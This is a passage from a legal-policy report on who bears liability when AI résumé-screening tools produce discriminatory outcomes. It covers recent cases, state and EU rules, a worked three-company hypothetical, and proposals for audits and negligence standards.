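Beeler ordered Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities. But they cover only one employer and will provide little evidence of how the tools treat applicants elsewhere.

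### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Another group of job applicants has sued on grounds that don't require proving a disparity. Their case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, began in California in January 2026. Eightfold's software builds profiles of applicants and scores them, and Mills reports that the applicants are using consumer-reporting law to accuse the company of doing this without adequate disclosure.

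The main federal statute of this kind is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers reports that companies compile about people for use in hiring. These companies must let people see their own files and dispute mistakes. An employer must give a person a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

A claimant who takes this route does not have to show that the vendor was anyone's agent, because the statute regulates the company that compiles the report. She also needs no data on other applicants and no proof of intent. If the violation was wilful, she can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, and the total can be large when there are thousands of applicants. The current federal opposition to disparate impact does not affect such a claim.

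But the claimant has to persuade the court that an applicant's score is a "consumer report" and that the vendor is a company the statute covers. Even if she wins, the law requires only disclosure and accuracy, so a vendor could show every applicant her score and still give lower scores to one group. The disclosures might help applicants bring a discrimination claim later. Claims Journal notes that there has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, partly because many people do not know that an employer used one.

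### Could the same reasoning reach a developer?

Workday and Eightfold both sell products made for hiring, so neither case tests whether a company that supplies a general-purpose model would be liable. Lin's reasoning supports arguments for and against liability.

A claimant could point out that a language model is very different from a spreadsheet. When a vendor prompts the model to identify which applicants seem most suitable, the model supplies the judgement. Lin held that the function an employer delegates matters, not whether a person or a machine performs it.

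The developer would argue that nobody delegated hiring to it. Agency ordinarily requires one party to agree to act for another, whereas a developer agrees to supply answers to whatever its customers ask and may not know that a particular request concerns a job. This argument is fairly strong when a vendor stands between the developer and the employer. It is weaker if the developer markets its model for screening applicants or becomes a vendor itself by selling a recruitment product.

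Lin's hypothetical about Black colleges also applies to the developer that supplies the vendor's model. If the developer knew that its model marked down graduates of those colleges and told neither the vendor nor the employer, no party that took part in the hiring would have intended the result. Lin's reason for holding vendors liable was to close this kind of gap, but the word "agent" may not be broad enough to cover the developer.

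### How newer laws divide responsibility

States have started to regulate automated hiring, and most of their rules put the main burden on the employer. From 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other job decisions. It also forbids them to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. An Illinois employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not know how its vendor's model worked.

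Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

California's rules cover vendors more clearly. Regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer on its behalf, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does the work. This is close to Lin's reading of the federal statutes. The regulations also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and they make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. An employer that relies on its tests in court would probably have to disclose them, whereas Workday kept its tests confidential.

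Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, imposes duties on both developers and deployers from 1 January 2027. It also has rules on fault and on contracts that shift liability between companies. These rules matter because a large vendor can often dictate terms to a small employer.

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and gives separate duties to the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. The provider of a hiring tool, usually the vendor, must check the data for bias, manage risks, document the system and give deployers instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is in use.

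The developer of a general-purpose model has the lighter duty of giving companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking applicants may itself become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act relies on regulators and fines, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation would still have to use discrimination law.

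### One tool, three companies

The hypothetical résumé screener shows how these rules work when three companies contribute to one disparity. The developer's model gives slightly lower scores to names typical of group B. The vendor prompts the model to mark down gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. The employer sets a high pass mark because it wants to interview fewer than 200 of its 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom are from each group. The table shows what would happen if one or more of these choices changed.

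| Version of the tool | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the employer used it | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Without the vendor's instruction | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Without the instruction, and with names hidden | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| As used, but with a lower pass mark | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |

The vendor's instruction accounts for 20 of the 25 places that separate the groups, and the model's response to names accounts for the other five. The pass mark is the same for every group, but it determines how much the lower scores matter. With a lower mark, most people who lose a few points would still pass, but the employer would have to interview 570 people instead of 175.

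The vendor could remove most of the disparity by deleting one line. It knows what the line says and could test its effect on sample résumés. To measure the effect on real applicants, it would need data that may belong to the employer, as in Workday's contract.

The employer has that data and could calculate the ratio of 0.75 in an afternoon. It might not be able to explain the figure, because it may never have seen the prompt, but it could still lower the pass mark, ask the vendor to hide names or buy another tool.

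The developer does not know the prompt or the pass mark, but it is in the best position to discover how the model responds to names. Without the vendor's instruction, the remaining gap between 100 and 95 is only 0.4 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in this employer's records. The developer could easily find it by running a paired test on 100,000 résumés, and could then correct the model for every customer at once.

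American law assigns the cost differently. A rejected applicant can bring a disparate impact claim against the employer for the whole disparity, and the employer must then justify an instruction it did not write. She can also sue the vendor if the court follows *Mobley*. She would probably recover nothing from the developer, although group B lost five places here because of its model, which may have a similar effect at thousands of other employers.

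An employer held liable may not be able to make the vendor or developer share the cost. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives a liable employer no right to make another responsible party pay a share. Unless state law provides that right, the employer depends on its contract with the vendor, and the vendor on its contract with the developer. An employer that wants protection would have to negotiate it before buying the tool, along with the right to see the prompt and the results of any bias tests.

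## How would an audit that follows the two doctrines assign responsibility?

An auditor could follow the order of proof in discrimination law by classifying the finding as disparate treatment or disparate impact, asking whoever controls that part of the system to explain it, and then testing the explanation. In the résumé example, the vendor would be responsible for most of the disparity, and the employer for using a tool it had not checked. The audit would also show that the developer's model reacts to names, but it usually would not show that the developer intended this.

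Some of these steps come from published proposals. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* offers courts and agencies a single framework for examining hiring algorithms under both doctrines. Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, would require an employer to explain a model that has unequal effects. The division of that duty among three companies and the findings that follow are this report's own, and no court or regulator has adopted them.

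### Sorting the finding

If changing only the name in a paired test changes the model's decision, the auditor treats the result as possible disparate treatment. The auditor treats unequal selection rates between groups under one neutral rule as possible disparate impact. A stated preference with no decision attached fits neither doctrine, so the auditor uses it only as a reason to run a paired test on decisions.

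Paired tests and stated-preference tests require only query access to the model. To measure what happened to real applicants, the auditor also needs the employer's logs of what the tool received and decided.

One tool can produce both kinds of finding. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at a higher rate than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants were selected at a higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise and could not show whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

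The researchers therefore rewrote each application in eight versions, with names and pronouns that signalled four races and two sexes. The eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, generally gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings. But removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the ratios between groups' selection rates, and the models could still infer race and sex from what remained. So a paired test that finds no racial difference does not prove that race plays no part in a tool's decisions.

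*PopResume* offers a way to further divide a gap in outcomes into the part that passes through job-related qualifications and the part that passes through proxies for the group. The employer would still have to show which features the job requires.

### Who has to explain it

An employer only has to state a reason in a disparate treatment case, but an audit should demand proof for both disparate treatment and disparate impact findings, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for any decision.

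Grimmelmann and Westreich use a fictional court opinion to show what a good explanation has to do. In it, a police force staffed by animals hires using a model that predicts job performance. Two meat-eating officers have actual performance scores of 100 and 200, and two plant-eating officers have 50 and 150. The model gives both meat-eaters 150 and both plant-eaters 100. These predictions are right on average, but each is the average for the officer's group, so the model might have learned only who eats meat.

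The fictional court rules that the police force must explain why the features in its model matter for police work, not just show that they correlate with performance. Running speed would be easy to justify, but a favourite pop song would need evidence. The requirement comes from 1997 guidance for banks, which accepted a factor in a credit score if it predicted repayment and had an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

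This proposal goes further than current law. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that neither doctrine currently considers the lack of an explanation, and that a model that predicts performance would seem to pass the usual test of business necessity. The proposal also suits a model with a list of weighted features better than a language model, whose developer may be unable to say why it gave a particular score. For a language model, the auditor should ask for explanations that someone can test by changing the prompt or the résumé and running the tool again.

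The employer may not have the information it needs. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that employers often get only high-level summaries from vendors, and that vendors can refuse to take part in New York City's required audits by citing trade secrets. Vendors see little of how their tools perform at each employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated.

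Each company should therefore have to explain only the part it controls. A company that refuses should not be able to defend itself with what it keeps secret. Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal, an employer could keep its model hidden but could not then use the model's accuracy as a defence.

### Testing the explanation

The auditor can answer an explanation with evidence of pretext, such as messages that give a different reason, or with a workable alternative. Proving pretext usually requires internal records, while access to the tool and its logs may be enough to show that an alternative would work.

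*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for using those records to trace fault. The method uses a diagram with an arrow from each company to the system it influenced, and rates each arrow heavy, moderate or light based on whether the company gave the system a harmful goal, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The evidence includes design documents, the code's change history, reports from staff who tried to make the system misbehave, and the system's logs.

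An auditor should date every piece of evidence behind the ratings and compare that date with the date of the decision. When Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to Workday, they argue that the company could foresee discrimination partly because the EEOC filed a brief in Derek Mobley's case. But the EEOC filed that brief more than a year after Mobley sued, so it is weak evidence of what Workday could foresee when it rejected him.

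Good records could make software easier to judge than people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that, with the right safeguards, algorithms make it far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred. This advantage depends on access to the records. An applicant who can only query a model may know less about its purpose than she could learn by questioning a manager under oath.

### Findings for the résumé screener

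The auditor has one finding under each doctrine, a name effect in the paired test and a gap of 25 places in the employer's logs. The auditor asks each company to explain its part.

The vendor discloses the line in its prompt that marks down employment gaps, and says that people with gaps tend to quit early. The auditor checks this against records of 200 people the employer hired before buying the tool, 40 of whom had gaps. If eight of those 40 and 32 of the other 160 left within a year, the rate is 20% for both groups, and the records do not support the vendor's explanation.

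If 20 of the 40 had left, the rate would be 50% and the vendor would have a reasonable case. The auditor would then have to find an alternative, such as counting only recent gaps, and show that it predicted early departures just as well while producing a smaller disparity.

The employer says it chose its pass mark based on the number of interviews it can hold. That is a legitimate reason to select few people, but not to select them by these scores. To justify using the scores, the employer needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better.

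The developer may be able to trace the name effect to associations in the model's training text. That would explain the effect but not justify it, because no job requires an employer to prefer one of two otherwise identical résumés based on the name.

| Company | What it must explain | Access the auditor needs | Finding if the explanation fails | What would make the finding more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
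| Developer | Why names change the scores | Queries to find the effect, training records to trace its source | Its model treats applicants differently by name, with no proof of intent | Instructions to favour a group, or an earlier test it ignored |
| Vendor | Why the prompt marks down gaps | The prompt, and logs to rerun the tool | It wrote a rule with an unjustified effect | Messages showing that it chose the rule to exclude group B |
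| Employer | Why this job needs this tool and pass mark | Applicant logs and performance records | It used an unjustified practice on its applicants | Continued use after it received the audit |

Each company could also avoid an adverse finding. The developer would need repeated paired tests that show no meaningful name effect. The vendor would need records that support its rule and no workable alternative to it. The employer would need a sound validation study and no better alternative. If the name effect remained but the developer's records showed no intent to create it, the auditor would report unequal treatment without assigning responsibility for it. American law currently gives applicants few ways to act on such a finding.

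The vendor's line accounts for 20 of the 25 places and the name effect for five. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that, under SB 26-189, Colorado courts will soon have to divide liability in discrimination cases between a tool's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. The article adds that a developer will not be liable if the deployer used the tool for something other than its intended purpose. The liability of a general-purpose model's developer will therefore depend largely on whether it intended the model for hiring.

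The count of lost places would help a court divide the fault, but it would not be enough to determine each party's share. The employer applied the same pass mark to both groups but never checked its own selection rates, and a court might reasonably assign it some of the fault for not checking.

Colorado's law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a large vendor could not shift its share of the liability to a small employer. But the law does not give applicants a new right to collect the full amount owed from any one company at fault, so an applicant might have to pursue each company separately.

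The law should also help with evidence. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, employers must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this duty, although applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law.

### Where the analogy fails

An exchange rate between lives doesn't involve an applicant, a decision or an injured party, so there is no practice for the developer to justify or the auditor to improve on. The exchange rate may be a good reason to distrust the model, but the audit can assign responsibility only after the model's preference has changed a decision about someone.

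Some audits compare groups that the law does not protect. Title VII does not cover immigration status, political opinion or social class, although each may correlate with a trait it does cover. Such a correlation can support a legal claim. In a case against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, tenants alleged that its scores put too much weight on credit history and too little on the guaranteed income from government housing vouchers. Federal housing law does not protect voucher holders as such, so the tenants argued that the scores disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

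The judge also let the claims against a landlord proceed, and wrote that landlords cannot "outsource" their duties under housing law to a vendor. SafeRent settled in 2024 and agreed that for five years, with some exceptions, it would not give landlords its score for voucher holders. Mukherjee and Chang treat these terms as evidence that a less discriminatory design was feasible. The terms support that conclusion, but they do not show that the new design worked equally well, because a company may accept a less useful product to end a lawsuit.

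The order of proof also begins after someone has lost a job or a home. If 1,000 employers like the one in the example used the same model, group B would lose about 5,000 places because of the name effect before the first audit was complete. A developer can run paired tests before release, but cannot yet show that a neutral rule is necessary for a particular job. Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that yearly audits assume a fixed system, while vendors may update a hiring tool many times between audits.

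Employers may also have an incentive to avoid testing their models. Grimmelmann and Westreich would reduce it by making the employer's knowledge irrelevant, so that an employer gains nothing from not knowing how its model works. However, the duty to explain starts only after a claimant has shown a disparity, which is hard if the employer keeps no data on applicants' race or sex.

*Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Paez, 2021) describes a stricter proposal by the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who would treat an employer's failure to audit and correct its hiring platform as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent. This would give employers a strong reason to audit. But failing to audit is poor evidence of intent, since a small employer may not know how to run an audit, and it is much better evidence of carelessness.

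### Judging care instead of intent

Several scholars would judge whether companies behaved reasonably instead of looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that the law already has two ways to deal with actors whose intentions cannot be discovered. It can ascribe an intention to them, as tort law does when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain, or hold them to an objective standard, such as the care a reasonable person would take. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI and make people and companies liable.

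They argue that courts require proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. For example, someone who criticises a public figure is liable only for a knowing or reckless falsehood, because a stricter rule would discourage people from speaking. AI programs have no such freedom to protect, and a company should not owe less care because it has replaced an employee with a program.

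Ayres and Balkin's approach works best against the developer in the résumé example. An applicant would have to show only that the developer failed to take reasonable care in choosing its training data, testing the model or fixing problems, not that anyone wanted the name effect. Ayres and Balkin also give separate duties to the company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that offers it to users, so their approach could cover all three companies in the example.

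Ascribing intent to models would work badly in discrimination law. Under *Feeney*, foreseeing an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. Business necessity also does not excuse intentional discrimination. If courts presumed that a model intended every foreseeable disparity, a warehouse that needed workers who could lift 50 pounds could lose its business necessity defence when a model applied that requirement, but keep it when a manager did. Ayres and Balkin analyze defamation and copyright, where this problem does not arise.

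*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. A court that took this approach could treat a consistent name penalty as intentional and a side effect of a lifting rule as unintentional. The court would still have to explain why a company should face a finding of intentional discrimination when nobody there intended to discriminate.

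Negligence avoids that difficulty. Paez builds on David Oppenheimer's argument that employers owe applicants a duty of care, and breach it when they could have prevented discrimination without giving up a legitimate business interest. The main obstacle is that negligence requires foreseeable harm, and an opaque model's mistakes are hard to predict. Paez replies that hiring algorithms are so likely to be biased that everyone should expect it. The applicant would only have to show that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would have to prove that it did.

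That reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no name effect in five leading models, so a court might not accept that bias in a new model is very likely. But Karvonen and Marks found large gaps after adding company details, so harm is still foreseeable for an employer that adds such details without testing them. Paez considers only employers that build their own models, and leaves open whether vendors should be liable.

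Under a negligence standard, a company that tested carefully but missed a disparity would owe applicants nothing, whereas a disparate impact claim could still succeed. Replacing disparate impact with negligence would therefore protect some people less, but adding negligence to disparate impact would help where no employer or agent is responsible.

Under product liability, the applicant would argue that the model had a defective design. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a driverless Cruise car that dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023 because its software misclassified a collision and the car tried to pull over. Other companies had published designs that stop the car after a crash, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. For a résumé tool, the safer design would be a version that removes the name effect and still identifies good applicants.

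Product liability would let an applicant sue a developer she had no dealings with. But it traditionally compensates physical injury and property damage, so a court or legislature would have to extend it to cover a lost chance at a job.

Companies might accept these duties more readily if they knew how to meet them. Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbour for copyright, which would give a defence to companies that take specified steps to reduce risk. A version for hiring could require companies to run paired tests before each release, correct any gap above a set size, and keep dated records. It would reward companies for testing, but applicants would bear the loss when a tool passed the required tests and still discriminated.

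### Four ways to regulate in advance

Legislators can also set rules that apply before anyone sues. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024 and identifies four methods. The table shows how each would apply to the résumé screener.

| Method | Rule for the screener | Best case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit a use | Employers may not let a model reject applicants | Nobody has to prove intent or trace a cause | Employers lose a useful tool, and human recruiters may be no fairer |
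| Regulate the process | Employers must tell applicants about the tool and offer human review | An applicant can get a mistake corrected | Each review corrects one case and leaves the tool unchanged |
| Regulate the inputs | The tool may not receive names, race or sex | Employers cannot openly use the trait | Other details reveal the trait, and employers can claim that the tool is blind to it |
| Regulate the outputs | Someone must test the tool for unequal results | Testing finds disparities whatever caused them | Many bills do not say what should follow, and required corrections may face constitutional challenges |

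Of the 44 bills that aimed to reduce bias, about 82% regulated outputs. The Harvard chapter takes this as a sign that legislators care about unequal results even when nobody intended them. The count includes bills that never passed, so it is limited evidence of what legislators were willing to enact.

The chapter adds that human review can help establish responsibility. If a recruiter sees a tool reject women month after month, the employer can no longer say it had no reason to look for an alternative.

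Colorado's 2024 law imposed a duty of reasonable care, close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature dropped the duty after critics said the law would stifle innovation. Ogletree Deakins notes that the replacement law's notices and disclosures cover job applicants. A rejected applicant will therefore know that a tool influenced the decision, but she will not learn from a disclosure about her own application how the tool treated the other 999 applicants.
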